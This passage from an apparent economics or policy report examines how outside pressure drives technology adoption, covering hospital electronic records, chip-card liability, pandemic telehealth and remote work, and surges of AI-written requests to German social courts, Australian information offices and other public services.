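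Dranove and colleagues instead estimated how adoption among independent hospitals varied with the amount each could expect from the scheme. Adoption rose from 48 per cent in 2008 to 77 per cent in 2011. They estimate that without the payments it would have reached 67 per cent in 2011 and 77 per cent by 2013, which implies that HITECH brought adoption forward by about two years.

The subsidy was also expensive. Hospitals that already had electronic records could claim it too, so each additional adoption cost $48 million, while an advanced system typically cost over $10 million. Dranove and colleagues suggest that some hospitals had good reasons to wait, since the savings were modest compared with the cost of installation. Much of the benefit also went to insurers rather than to the hospital that paid for the system.

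The two studies differ partly because they count different things. Dranove and colleagues counted a hospital as an adopter once it had signed a contract for either of two advanced functions, and their data end in 2011, when payments were only beginning. By a stricter measure, 28 per cent of acute care hospitals had at least a basic electronic record in 2011, according to the American Hospital Association's *HHS: Hospital EHR use, data exchange continue to climb*. The payments may have done more to get systems working than to get contracts signed. The studies also differ in that the estimate that hospitals would have caught up by 2013 is a projection, whereas Adler-Milstein and Jha observed what happened up to 2015.

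In that year, adoption was higher among hospitals that could claim larger incentives. Some 84 per cent of acute care hospitals had at least a basic record, compared with 55 per cent of children's hospitals, which could claim from Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, but not from Medicare. Among psychiatric hospitals, which could claim nothing, the share was 15 per cent.

Mental health providers have since caught up a good deal. In 2024, 68 per cent of American facilities treating mental illness or addiction kept only electronic records and another 25 per cent used both electronic and paper records, according to *Electronic Health Record Adoption and Exchange Capabilities* (2026) from ONC, the federal office for health technology. These facilities are a broader group than psychiatric hospitals, so the figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. They do suggest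 that much of the subsidy's effect was to speed up adoption that would have happened anyway.

Adoption lasted among the subsidised hospitals. ONC's *Non-federal Acute Care Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption* reports that more than 99 per cent of acute care hospitals had a certified system in 2024. The subsidies had ended by then, but the penalties kept some pressure on hospitals. Few would return to paper now even if that pressure ended.

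### Card readers and the cost of fraud

The American card industry used a financial penalty with a fixed start date to encourage the move to chip cards. A chip card produces new data for each payment, so a criminal cannot copy it as easily as a magnetic stripe. Britain had nearly finished moving to chips by 2006, but the American card networks announced their plans only in 2011 and 2012. As Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas (2018) explain in *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States*, no government required the change. The networks instead changed who paid for counterfeit fraud. Until October 2015, the bank that issued the card generally paid. After that, the shop paid if the customer's card had a chip that the shop could not read.

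Shops had at least three years' notice, but most began taking chip cards only after the penalty had begun. Visa counted 392,000 locations taking them in September 2015, probably about 8 per cent of American storefronts. The share was 36 per cent a year later, according to Visa (2016). Dark Reading's *Visa: EMV Cards Drove 70% Decline in Fraud* reports that it was nearly 60 per cent when Visa published its fraud figures for September 2017. PYMNTS put it at about 75 per cent in March 2019, more than three years after the penalty began.

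Some shops were late through no fault of their own, because a chip reader had to be certified before it could take chip payments, and many small and medium-sized shops were still waiting for certification in October 2015. Visa partly relaxed its rules in 2016. From July, banks could no longer pass the cost of counterfeit fraud under $25 on to shops, and from October they could pass on only ten fraudulent payments per account.

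Hayashi and colleagues measured how much the penalty cost by comparing the year to September 2014 with the year to September 2016. Shops' fraud losses on in-person signature payments rose sixfold as a share of sales. In the second period, shops lost more than $900 per million dollars of magnetic-stripe sales, compared with about $2 per million of chip sales. Overall fraud on stripe payments had not risen, so the increase came mainly from the new rule. For a shop with a million dollars of card sales, $900 a year is a good reason to buy a terminal costing a few hundred dollars.

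Petrol pumps are a useful comparison because the networks postponed the penalty there. The original date was October 2017, according to Digital Transactions' *No Time Like Now*, and two extensions moved it to April 2021. In a 2019 survey reported in Convenience Store News' *EMV Compliance at the Forecourt Still Lagging* (2020), 86 per cent of fuel sites could take chip cards throughout the shop, where the penalty already applied, but only 14 per cent could take them at all their pumps. The same companies run the shop and the pumps, so differences in management or size cannot explain the gap.

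The difference in cost could explain some of it, though. *Majority of C-Stores Don't Accept Chip Cards at Pump* (2020) reports that vendors put the cost of upgrading the pumps at about $100,000 a site. At a loss of $900 per million dollars, a site selling $5 million of fuel by card would lose $4,500 a year and need 22 years to recover the cost. Fraud at pumps may well have been above average, but it would have had to be several times the average for the upgrade to pay for itself quickly. American Banker's *EMV deadline nears for gas stations, but many won't make it* describes the threat of fraud losses as less compelling for petrol stations than for other retailers. For some stations R probably never exceeded A, in which case the deadline was not a forcing event.

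The approaching deadline still had some effect. NACS (2020), the convenience-store trade body, reported that the share of surveyed companies with no chip-ready pumps fell from 70 per cent in 2019 to 52 per cent in early 2020. By the deadline in April 2021, 48 per cent of fuel merchants were compliant, according to a survey by the payments company ACI Worldwide, *Less than half of major fuel merchants meet extended EMV deadline* (2021). Convenience Store News reported that fraud charges passed back to merchants nearly tripled between January and May that year, so companies that had missed the deadline began to pay for the delay.

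The second part of the test cannot settle this case, because the liability rule is still in force. The change was also shallow. Staff put the card in a different slot and otherwise worked as before. Visa counted a location as chip-activated if it had completed one chip transaction in the previous thirty days. American credit cards still used signatures where other countries used PINs, and a signature does little to stop someone from using a stolen card.

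### Telehealth and remote work in the pandemic

The Covid-19 pandemic put much stronger pressure on almost all firms at once. According to the US Department of Health and Human Services, about one in a thousand Medicare primary-care visits took place by phone or video in February 2020, and more than four in ten did in April.

Seeing patients in person had become dangerous, and at the same time the government had waived rules that made telehealth unattractive. Medicare had normally paid for a remote visit only if the patient lived in a rural area and joined from an approved site, such as a clinic. It dropped both requirements, let more kinds of practitioner offer remote visits, and paid for some visits held by telephone alone. The surge is weak evidence of how inert doctors had been, since Medicare would not have paid for most of these visits before 2020.

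Most of the increase in remote visits did not last. According to Medicare's data, nearly half of its patients had a remote visit in the spring quarter of 2020, but only about one in eight had one in the last quarter of 2023, which was still well above the level before the pandemic. Psychiatrists and therapists kept far more of their remote visits than other clinicians, probably because they seldom need to examine patients physically.

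This test is also incomplete, because the waivers have continued past the end of the emergency. Congress has extended them repeatedly, often for short periods. They lapsed on 30 January 2026, and Congress restored them retroactively, as the Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health's *Medicare Telehealth Waivers Extended Through 2027* (2026) reports. The current extension runs to 31 December 2027. A clinic deciding whether to rebuild its appointments around video has had to guess whether Medicare would still pay for the visits a year later.

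Remote work gives better evidence of a lasting change, because employers could order their staff back once the lockdowns ended. The economists Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis have tracked it with regular surveys. Americans worked about 7 per cent of paid days from home in 2019 and about 60 per cent in May 2020. Since 2023 the figure has stayed a little under 30 per cent, which is roughly half the peak but about four times the 2019 level.

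Without the pandemic, working from home would plausibly have taken decades to reach this level, since it had been rising slowly even though most of the technology already existed. But this is an extrapolation from the earlier trend, because no group of similar firms escaped the pandemic. The lasting part of the increase is easier to explain by what people learned than by continuing pressure. Managers who had doubted that staff would work at home found out whether they did, and many employees came to expect the option.

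### Whether pressure cures inertia

These cases show that pressure can get firms to buy or try something. It is less clear whether pressure makes them reorganise, and one well-known theory predicts the opposite. *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (1981), by Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton, reviews research on individuals, groups and organisations under threat. It argues that threatened organisations take in less information, concentrate decisions among fewer people and fall back on what they already do well. This helps when the threat is familiar, such as a recession that calls for cutting costs, but does harm when the old response no longer works.

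At the newspapers Gilbert studied, fear of the internet loosened spending but hardened routines. It led the newspapers to put serious money into websites, but it also led senior managers to take control of the sites and cut back on experiments. The early sites mostly reproduced the printed paper, and their staff tried to sell advertising in much the same way as before. Routines loosened where outsiders had a say in decisions and the online business was separate from the newspaper.

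Gilbert used detailed case histories from one industry, newspapers, which may be unusual because their editors and advertising staff had decades of shared habits. The pattern would still be a problem for a threatened insurer, whose board might triple the AI budget but require its own approval for every project and ask each department to automate what it does now.

Elaine Romanelli and Michael Tushman (1994) followed 25 American minicomputer makers founded between 1967 and 1969. Most of the fundamental transformations came in short bursts in which strategy, structure and the distribution of power changed together. Small changes did not add up to a transformation. Major changes in a firm's environment and the arrival of a new chief executive each made a transformation more likely.

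Romanelli and Tushman's result does not necessarily contradict Gilbert's. A threat may make existing managers more rigid, while a shock that also brings in new people breaks the routines. But Romanelli and Tushman studied young companies in a fast-moving industry, and an insurer founded in 1890 might have more to unlearn. They also measured whether firms transformed, not whether transforming was a good idea. Hannan and Freeman's theory predicts that many firms would fail as a result of transforming.

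Marcie Tyre and Wanda Orlikowski (1994) examined how people in three manufacturing and service organisations modified new technology after it arrived. They found that users explored the technology and changed it to suit their work for a brief period just after installation. Routines then formed around the technology as it stood, including its unsolved problems. Later changes came in bursts, when something went wrong or users discovered a new possibility.

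A firm that installs a system a week before a penalty begins will probably spend the period when change is easiest just getting it to run. By the time it runs reliably, staff have learned to work around its faults. Nurses at a hospital might, for instance, copy figures between two screens because nobody had time to connect them, and still be doing so five years later. Tyre and Orlikowski's result suggests that such a firm should plan a second disruption, such as a redesign a year later, so that people have a reason to look at the system again.

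### From remote work to generative AI

A forcing event may also make later technologies easier to adopt. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (Schubert, 2026) tests whether firms that the pandemic pushed into remote work were quicker to adopt generative AI. In the study's model, a firm can reuse part of what it builds for one technology when it adopts the next. Suppose generative AI needs 10 units of digital capability and a firm can reuse half of what it already has. A firm with 3 units must build 10 − 1.5 = 8.5 units. If remote work has added another 4 units, it must build only 10 − 3.5 = 6.5.

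Schubert measures firms' use of both technologies from the text of nearly all American online job advertisements. Remote work is the share of a firm's advertisements from January 2021 to September 2022 that offered remote or hybrid work. Generative AI adoption is the share in the year to September 2024 that mentioned generative AI tools or skills. The AI measure captures what a firm formally asks of new staff, so it misses employees who use chatbots on their own initiative. It also misses firms that were hardly hiring, and it does not show how deeply a firm uses AI. Across industries, it agrees reasonably well with what companies told investors about their own use.

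Technically minded firms might take up both technologies for the same reason. Schubert therefore looks for firms that faced outside pressure to allow remote work because they hired in cities where many other employers could offer it. Two firms with similar jobs could face different pressure depending on where they hired. This comparison of more and less exposed firms comes close to the first part of the test for a forcing event.

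On this estimate, a firm whose share of advertisements for remote jobs was 10 percentage points higher had a 0.4-point higher share mentioning generative AI. The difference between occupations in the same firm was 0.7 points. These effects are very large, because only about 0.1 per cent of the average firm's advertisements mentioned generative AI. A simple comparison that ignores the source of the pressure gives a much smaller effect. Schubert's explanation is that firms that chose remote work freely were less inclined towards AI, but an unmeasured feature of office-heavy cities could also inflate the larger estimate.

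Several checks make that less likely. The result holds in comparisons within the same city and when San Jose, San Francisco and Seattle are excluded. Using long commutes as the source of pressure gives a similar result. Pandemic pressure does not predict which firms were already hiring more AI specialists between 2017 and 2019. Leaving out technology companies halves the effect across firms but hardly changes the effect within firms.

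Firms that went remote hired more managers and people with data skills, and firms that already had such staff were more likely to turn their exposure to generative AI into adoption. Hiring for remote work therefore seems to have been a complementary investment that later helped firms adopt AI. But the effect of remote work on adoption was more than twice as large at firms that later required staff to come into the office. Schubert reads this as a sign that firms for which remote work went badly used AI to get round its problems. The finding is only suggestive, because Schubert treated firms missing from a website that lists office requirements as having none, and the listed firms may differ in other ways.

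### When forced adoption goes deep

Firms under outside pressure tend to do what they are measured on. The card networks asked only that shops' terminals read chips, and shops bought terminals that did. HITECH went further by paying for "meaningful use". For example, a hospital had to enter medication orders electronically for more than 30 per cent of its patients on medication and give patients electronic copies of their records on request. By 2023, 95 per cent of acute care hospitals let patients read their clinical notes online (Anzalone, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *The digital divide in adoption and advanced use of electronic health records*). Among the mental health and addiction facilities that HITECH left out, only 44 per cent of those that had given up paper entirely offered patients their records online in 2024.

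Requirements of this kind do not provide the staff and money that deeper use needs. Anzalone and colleagues found that rural hospitals had caught up with urban ones on certified systems by 2023, at 99 and 100 per cent. But rural hospitals had been 25 percentage points behind on comprehensive systems in 2016, and they remained 5 to 15 points behind on exchanging records with other organisations. They were also 14.5 points less likely to collect data on patients' social needs, such as housing, which were not a focus of the early payments. Anzalone and colleagues attribute the gap to thin margins, small technical teams and high staff turnover. The figures come from a voluntary survey that about half of hospitals answered. They show which functions a hospital had, so actual use may be lower.

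A deadline works better if firms believe it and can meet it. The pump deadline was postponed twice, which put companies that had prepared on time at a disadvantage, much as the EU's postponement of its AI rules did. In 2015, some shops that had bought the equipment still paid the penalty because they were waiting for certification. A similar shortage could arise with AI if many firms needed the same few specialists in the same year. Adoption would then become more expensive just as firms came under more pressure to adopt.

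Firms are also more likely to keep using a technology after the pressure ends if it is worth having anyway. Therapists kept seeing patients by video, while most other doctors went back to seeing them in person. With AI, if a firm's net overhang is positive once the event is over, the event has mainly overcome inertia. Otherwise, the firm will probably do the minimum and drop even that when it can.

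Alternatives to adoption matter most when outside pressure requires a result but leaves the method open. For example, a regulator might require an insurer to settle simple claims within five days. The insurer could rebuild the process around AI, but it could also hire more claims handlers, which would be quicker and need no new system. Hiring would let it meet the deadline, but it would then have more staff trained in the old process, and so more to reorganise if it turned to AI later.

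## Automated demand: the argument that other people's AI forces organisations to adopt their own

Some people expect that hiring more staff will soon stop being a realistic alternative to adopting AI, because customers, applicants and litigants now have AI too. They point to automated demand, meaning requests, claims, orders or messages that outsiders' software produces or sends to an organisation. Public services provide the best evidence so far, because many publish their caseloads and few can choose whom they serve.

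The argument has five premises and a conclusion.

| Step | Main objection |
|---|---|
| 1. AI makes a request almost free to write and send | Writing may be a small part of the cost, if the sender also has to pay a fee, prove an identity or turn up in person |
| 2. More requests arrive, or longer ones | Hardship or a change in the law can also raise demand |
| 3. The organisation must answer them | Many organisations can refuse requests, or deal with similar ones together |
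| 4. Its staff cannot keep up | It can hire, or let people wait |
| 5. Only AI can process so many | A simpler form may do the job, and staff must still deal with what the AI gets wrong |
| 6. So the organisation adopts AI | The law may forbid it to automate the decision, and it may use AI for one small step only |

### The arithmetic of a surge

Suppose a public office pays its staff €20 to deal with each request, and an AI system would cost €500,000 to set up and €2 a request to run. The AI would save €18 a request, so if the office has to recover the set-up cost within a year, it would need about 27,800 requests that year to break even. An office that receives 10,000 requests a year would spend €200,000 on staff or €520,000 on AI, and its volume would have to nearly triple before AI saved money.

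The break-even volume depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumption | Requests a year at which AI pays |
|---|---|
| As above | 27,800 |
| The office can spread the set-up cost over three years | 9,300 |
| Staff must finish 30 per cent of requests after the AI has processed them | 41,700 |
| Requests get longer, so each costs staff €40 | 13,200 |

With three years to recover the cost, the office should have bought the system before any surge in requests, so a surge would only have overcome its inertia. The length of requests can matter as much as their number. If AI-written requests take staff twice as long to read, a rise of about a third in the number of requests is enough.

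If volume reaches 30,000 and the first set of assumptions holds, AI is slightly cheaper than staff. But the office has other choices, whose costs are equally hypothetical.

| Response | Requests handled | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hire more staff | 30,000 | €600,000 |
| Adopt AI | 30,000 | €560,000 |
| Check identities and allow one request a person, at a cost of €80,000 | 18,000 | €440,000 |
| Spend €100,000 on a simpler form that halves staff time | 30,000 | €400,000 |
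| Charge a fee, which costs €50,000 to collect | 12,000 | €290,000 |
| Refuse everything after the first 10,000 | 10,000 | €200,000 |

Under the earlier definition of a forcing event, the surge forces the office to adopt AI only if no cheaper response is available. Fees, identity checks and limits all reduce the number of requests by adding friction. The costs in the table leave out the effects on people whom this friction turns away.

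### How researchers found 84 cases

The widest survey of such surges is Schmitz, Hammond and Chan's *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026). They define agentic flooding as a surge in the number or complexity of requests that is caused by AI agents and substantially strains the service receiving them. They count ordinary chatbots as agents because most can now use tools such as web search.

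They looked at 13 areas of government, such as benefits, tax and courts, in 12 countries. For each pair of country and area, a language model with web access suggested services that might be affected, which produced 2,288 candidates. The model then searched for evidence on each one, and a second, more sceptical pass reviewed the result. A person checked every case before accepting or rejecting it. To qualify, a service had to meet three criteria:

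- There was a specific way in which AI could have made requests cheaper.
- Officials or another good source had described a matching change in demand.
- The government body itself, or a reputable outside source, had attributed the change to AI.

Eighty-four services in 11 jurisdictions qualified. Of these, 19 were in courts and legal services, 10 in complaints to regulators and 9 in benefits. In 58 cases, or 69 per cent, officials said AI was involved, and in the other 26 only outside sources did.

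In 87 per cent of the cases, a language model wrote the complaint or claim and a person submitted it by hand. Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence yet of more sophisticated use, such as agents navigating government websites on their own. Most of the "agentic" flooding so far has therefore involved little that a chatbot could not do. However, the method would have missed much of any agent use, because nobody can tell whether a person or an agent ticked the boxes on a form, whereas a judge can often recognise AI prose in a forty-page brief.

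Requests became more complex in 76 cases and more numerous in 50. Both changes occurred in 42 cases, leaving 34 where requests only became more complex and 8 where they only became more numerous. Premise 2 is therefore more often true of the length of requests than of their number, and limiting each person to one request would not prevent someone from submitting a 300-page one.

The design collected only positive cases, so it cannot show how common flooding is. It also does not show that most services are unaffected. Candidates failed mainly because nobody had publicly blamed AI, and a busy office may never have said anything. The design cannot show that AI caused any of the surges either. Only 25 of the cases have figures for volume over time, and some of those series began rising before ChatGPT came out.

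Schmitz and colleagues reply that any other explanation would have to account for many officials in different countries making the same mistake independently. That is a fair point, but the officials may not be independent. They read the same news, and officials with a growing backlog may find it easier to blame chatbots than their office's own decisions or budget.

Governments had responded explicitly in 56 per cent of the cases, often with no more than guidance on using AI. They introduced AI tools in 21 cases, added friction in 14 and made small redesigns in 13. AI tools were the most common of these three responses, which gives the argument some support. But three quarters of the services had not introduced AI tools in response, and the vast majority of the tools handled a single step. In Brazil, for example, AI helps detect fake medical certificates submitted with claims for disability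 benefit. In Britain it sorts opinions in large batches of comments on local plans.

Even the 21 cases do not show that the surge caused the adoption, because they are not compared with services that had no surge, and public bodies everywhere were trying AI in these years. Schmitz and colleagues also did not measure whether any of the responses worked.

### German social courts

Germany's social courts hear disputes about benefits, pensions, health insurance and support for disabled people. Claimants pay no court fee and need no lawyer. They can ask for an urgent order, which gives them provisional help while the main lawsuit continues. Walsroder Zeitung's *Sozialgerichte* (2026) reports that, according to a survey by a judges' journal, lawsuits rose by 10 per cent in 2025 and urgent applications by 47 per cent.

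Figures from individual courts show the same pattern. New cases in Hesse rose from 17,067 to 20,330 while the number of judges' posts stayed the same, according to the annual review by the state's higher social court (Hessisches Landessozialgericht, *Die hessische Sozialgerichtsbarkeit 2025/2026*, 2026). In the first quarter of 2026, new cases were 46 per cent higher than a year earlier. The social court in Duisburg received 1,080 urgent applications in 2025, up from 705. Its *Pressebericht 2025* (Sozialgericht Duisburg, 2026) says there is much to suggest that AI was largely responsible for the increase. Many applicants had no lawyer and used free chatbots to get round a language barrier or the shortage of specialists.

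That shortage is severe. Germany has about 1,600 specialist lawyers in social law and seven times as many in employment law, according to a parliamentary paper from the Bundestag. Social law also pays badly. *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* (Sell, 2026) quotes a claimants' adviser who calculates that a lawyer typically earns about €515, including tax, for an urgent case without a hearing. Without a chatbot, many claimants would probably have had no help at all.

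The briefs have become longer as well as more numerous. Schmitz and colleagues report that some ran to more than 4,000 pages. The Hessian court complains that the briefs often contain false facts and incorrect references to case law. When a judge asks a question, the claimant may reply with another long AI-written brief containing new errors. NRV (2026), an association of judges, says that courts have a duty to examine AI-written submissions carefully, so premise 3 holds more firmly here than almost anywhere else.

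It is less certain that AI caused the surge. Nobody counts AI-written filings, and Sell's article reports another possible cause, growing financial pressure on people with low incomes. There were 125 per cent more urgent cases against job centres, which pay basic income support, in January to July 2026 than in the same months of 2025. The Hessian court also mentions the weak economy and the cost of living. A stricter benefits law is probably adding to the caseload now, but it took effect on 1 July 2026, too late to explain the rise in 2025.

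At the court in Duisburg, urgent applications about basic income support rose by 45 per cent in 2025, while ordinary lawsuits about it rose by only 1 per cent. Chatbots could produce that pattern by suggesting an urgent application to everyone, but so could hardship, if more people have run out of money and cannot wait. Courts could learn more about the cause by comparing the growth in urgent applications from claimants with and without lawyers, since hardship should increase applications from both groups and chatbots should mainly increase those from people without lawyers.

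The surge is real, but its size also depends on the starting year, because caseloads had been falling for several years before it. Hesse's social courts received 27,879 cases in 2018, far more than in 2025, though health insurance disputes had jumped to 10,720 in 2018. Excluding those disputes, the two years are almost level, at about 17,200 cases each. North Rhine-Westphalia's social courts received 89,384 lawsuits in 2018 and 66,308 in 2025, according to Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026).

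Staff had roughly kept up by the end of 2025. Duisburg's backlog grew by 4.4 per cent, and the average lawsuit took 13.65 months, down from 14.8, although the court had about 6 per cent less judicial time than the year before. Hesse's social courts closed 8 per cent more cases and dealt with urgent ones faster. These figures may understate the strain on the courts, since the surge began in the second half of the year and the average duration covers only finished cases. In August 2026 the president of the Federal Social Court warned in an interview with Rath (2026), in *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht*, that the justice system could become blocked.

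The Hessian court wants more staff, more AI and a rethink of free access. The AI would register cases, check claimants' income and assets, summarise long briefs and verify references to case law. Judges would still decide every case, so if the court gets what it asks for, the flood will have led to the use of AI only for preparatory work.

Some of this might have happened without a flood. heise's *Artificial intelligence in court* reports that the German judiciary bases its plans on an AI strategy from the summer of 2025, when the rise at Duisburg was only beginning.

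On 19 November 2026 the justice ministers of Germany's states set up a working group on AI-written submissions (Krempl, *Herbsttreffen*, 2026). The group is to make proposals by spring 2027, and one idea is to add friction through a small charge for starting an urgent case. *Immer mehr KI-Klagen an Sozialgerichten* (Deutschlandfunk, 2026) reports that Saxony and Hesse had proposed a fee and that a social welfare association objected.

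### Freedom of information requests in Australia

A freedom of information request makes a public body search its records and release what it finds, unless an exemption applies. A request may be only one sentence long, but officials still have to find the documents, consult the people they concern and black out protected passages. AI can therefore cause trouble by increasing the number of requests without making them longer, and Schmitz and colleagues classify the Australian surge as an increase in number only.

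The Australian government cited a wave of AI-generated requests when it considered bringing back the application fees it had abolished in 2010. The bill it introduced in September 2025 provided for fees, barred anonymous requests and let agencies refuse requests that would take more than 40 hours to process. All three measures discourage or restrict requests, and none requires an agency to use AI.

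A fee works fairly well against a surge in the number of requests. At a hypothetical A$30 per request, someone who wants to see their own immigration file pays once, while someone whose software sends a thousand requests pays A$30,000. But a local reporter who sends fifty requests a year would pay A$1,500. Software might also combine many questions into one request to save money, so the number of requests could fall while the work stayed the same.

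This example is a reason for caution about the 69 per cent of cases in which officials blamed AI. The same bill widened the exemption for cabinet documents, which has nothing to do with how people write their requests. Opposition and crossbench politicians called the changes undemocratic. A government that wants to release less information has a motive to describe requests as machine-made, even if many of them are.

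British law already lets public bodies turn away some requests without introducing a new fee. Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* points out that they can refuse a request that would exceed a cost limit, or one that is vexatious or repeated. None of these rules was written with AI in mind, and the official guidance on vexatious requests concentrates on a request's burden, motive and value. A council could therefore refuse a pointless and expensive request whether a person or a chatbot wrote it, but would struggle to refuse a sensible one just because a chatbot had drafted it.

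### Friction is faster

Schmitz and colleagues expect that governments will usually be able to stop flooding, often by adding friction. An office that already takes payments can raise a fee quickly, and Japanese officials used internet addresses to block submissions to a public consultation. Shared registers and standard forms can take years to introduce, need several agencies to cooperate and often require new laws. A government that waits until a surge arrives may therefore have time only to add friction.

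This prediction weakens premise 5 in the short term, because an organisation that can reduce the number of requests does not need a machine to read them. Friction may work less well later. Software can already pass many of the picture puzzles that websites use to block bots, and a committed campaigner will pay a fee. Charging people to apply for welfare is also illegal in many places.

Tom Loosemore, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, thinks governments are badly unprepared. In Computer Weekly's *Flood warning*, he argues that many public services stay affordable only because they are so slow and confusing that eligible people give up. He describes asking an AI agent whether his house was in a fair band for council tax, the British local property tax. It told him his band was higher than his neighbours' and offered to take the matter further. Loosemore stopped it there, but he thinks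 that with one more click, and for about 12 pence, it would have gathered evidence on neighbouring houses, written an appeal and submitted it.

Loosemore's experiment shows how much easier it could become to make a request, but the agent never submitted the appeal. He expects the surge within a couple of years. As evidence that it has started, he cites a rise of more than 60 per cent in benefit appeals since 2022, but he says only that AI might account for such increases. That comparison also starts just after the pandemic, when demand for many services was unusual. Loosemore is a consultant on public services, so he benefits if governments agree that those services need redesigning.

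Loosemore disagrees with Schmitz and colleagues less than their tone suggests. Both think services rely on hidden obstacles, and both would rather prepare than add friction. Schmitz and colleagues describe the strain so far as moderate and consider a collapse unlikely, largely because friction has worked in earlier surges. Loosemore thinks adding friction would start an arms race between governments and citizens that both would lose. They disagree about whether agents will learn to get past obstacles faster than governments can build them, and no one has yet observed agents doing so on a large scale.

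Loosemore himself wants governments to clarify or tighten the rules so that fewer cases are arguable, and does not conclude that they must respond to other people's AI by adopting their own. If the criteria for a tax band were exact, people could use an AI agent to find out that an appeal would fail, and might never file it. He admits that such rules would remove some useful grey areas.

RadicalxChange's *Building the Canals Before the Flood*, a blog post from a group that campaigns for better democratic tools, argues for building capacity. In its main example, supporters of a go-kart track used AI to send the City of Sydney 3,682 submissions on one planning application, compared with a previous record of 800. The track's operator said that staff would need 45 days to read all 345,000 words. The submissions average about 94 words each, and one person reading 240 words a minute would finish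 them in 24 hours, or three working days. If the job takes 45 days, most of the time must go on logging and answering the submissions.

The group proposes software that looks for positions supported by people who otherwise disagree, so that ten thousand identical letters count as one view. A council that treats letters this way needs software, though fairly simple software might be enough. German and Japanese officials have dismissed submissions to some consultations in batches, which requires less software.

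### The people friction shuts out

An organisation that uses a fee to cut its requests from 30,000 to 12,000 cannot easily tell who would have made the other 18,000. Friction deters people according to their money, time and confidence, which may have little to do with the strength of their case. Schmitz and colleagues note that friction falls hardest on poorer people and those less able to use digital services.

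The German figures suggest that a fee would turn away some people with good claims. In 2025, about a third of completed lawsuits against job centres led to at least a partial correction of the decision, according to the expert report that Sell discusses. Urgent applications succeed less often. Of those that Hessian judges decided by order, 10 per cent succeeded fully and 6 per cent partly, though many others ended in a settlement or a concession. If a fee deterred a thousand such applicants at random, about 160 would otherwise have won something. An urgent case may concern next month's rent, so deterring an applicant can do serious harm.

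The Hessian court replies that every other branch of the German courts charges fees and gives legal aid to people who cannot pay. It adds that charges would raise lawyers' pay, and that more lawyers would mean shorter briefs and fewer hopeless claims. This is reasonable, but in the first quarter of 2026, 37 per cent of new cases in Hesse concerned benefits for people in need, most of whom would presumably qualify for legal aid. Exempting them would mean the charge did little to reduce some of the fastest-growing caseloads, while charging them would exclude people because they are poor. German legal aid also depends on a case having some prospect of success, so a judge would still have to look at the file.

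Other responses reduce the work without turning anyone away. The judges' association NRV suggests assisted online access to the courts, where claimants get help setting out the essentials. *When AI floods government services* (2026), an article from the Dutch research organisation TNO, goes further and points out that a government needs no applications for a benefit it pays automatically to everyone entitled to it. Claimants then have no reason to use a chatbot to apply, so better use of the government's own records can remove the demand that AI would otherwise have to process.

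### When automated demand would force adoption

The objections to the argument can be turned into conditions. An organisation has to adopt AI because of automated demand only if all of these hold:

1. It has a duty to answer each request, so it cannot ignore the extra ones.
2. It has no lawful way to ration them through fees, limits or refusals.
3. The volume is beyond what it can afford to staff, even with a simpler process.
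4. Software can check whether a request is correct, so that staff do not have to redo the work.
5. The law and its regulators permit it to automate.

The table applies the conditions to the two cases above and to German employees' tax returns. Schmitz and colleagues name tax administration as a service that AI may soon flood, since many people who now skip a voluntary return that would bring them a small refund could use AI to file one.

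| Condition | Social courts | Australian information requests | German tax returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No lawful rationing | For now, but ministers are considering a charge | No, since Parliament can bring back a fee | Largely, though each person files only once a year |
| Volume beyond staffing | Partly, as backlogs grew slowly in 2025 | Unclear | Possible, but not yet observed |
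| Software can check requests | References and income, but not whether a claim is just | It can find documents, but not easily judge the harm of releasing them | Largely, against employers' records |
| Permission to automate | For preparation only | For searching, but an authorised officer decides | Yes, the law allows fully automatic assessments |

The tax office comes closest to meeting all five, but it has little left to adopt. Software can easily check its requests, so automating the work was worthwhile long before chatbots existed. Services that have not automated by now often have requests that are hard to check, as the courts do, and a surge does not make them easier to check. Automated demand should therefore have its greatest effect on organisations whose requests software can check but whose volume was previously too small to justify the set-up cost, like the office with 10,000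 requests a year.

Two of the conditions could change quickly. Better models will be able to check more kinds of request, and cheaper ones will lower the break-even volume. If the set-up cost of €500,000 in the example fell to €150,000, AI would save money above about 8,300 requests, and an office receiving 10,000 would have reason to adopt it even without a surge. The same progress would also help the people sending requests, but a surge would be less necessary to explain why offices adopt AI.

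## Private firms facing automated customers, applicants and attackers

Firms have more ways than public bodies to cope with a surge in requests without adopting AI. A shop can turn a customer away, raise its prices or stop answering the phone, while a tax office has to deal with everyone who files. Firms can also lose more by refusing, because the customer may go to a rival. Long before AI, large companies threatened to take their business elsewhere to make suppliers adopt new technology, and the threat worked much better for electronic orders than for radio tags.

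### Electronic orders and radio tags

Electronic data interchange (EDI) lets one company's computer send an order or invoice straight to another's in an agreed format. A large buyer saves most when all its suppliers use EDI, since otherwise it has to run a second system for the rest. American car makers required their suppliers to use it, and some large manufacturers and department stores threatened to drop suppliers that did not.

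Iacovou, Benbasat and Dexter proposed in *Electronic Data Interchange and Small Organizations* (1995) that a small firm's response to electronic data interchange (EDI) depends on outside pressure, the benefits its managers expect, and its readiness, meaning its money and technical skill. They interviewed managers at seven suppliers to the government of British Columbia, which planned to move its purchasing to EDI. Pressure best explained which suppliers were willing to adopt it. A food wholesaler made 20 per cent of its C$18.5 million annual sales to the government, so about C$3.7 million was at stake, while basic EDI software could cost a few hundred dollars. Its manager saw little advantage in EDI but was willing to install it. A video producer and a printing firm, each with less than 8 per cent of sales to the government, were reluctant.

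Pressure had much less effect on how deeply firms used EDI. All five suppliers that did not yet have EDI planned to run it on a separate computer, print out the messages and process them by hand. Connecting EDI to a firm's own ordering and billing could cost more than $10,000, and firms did so only if they had the resources and their managers expected a benefit. One office-furniture retailer bought 60 per cent of its products from a supplier that had installed and maintained the system and trained the staff. The retailer's software could then turn a salesperson's room layout directly into an order, and the retailer needed fewer order clerks. The study covered only seven firms, five of which were describing plans, so it illustrates this pattern more than it proves it.

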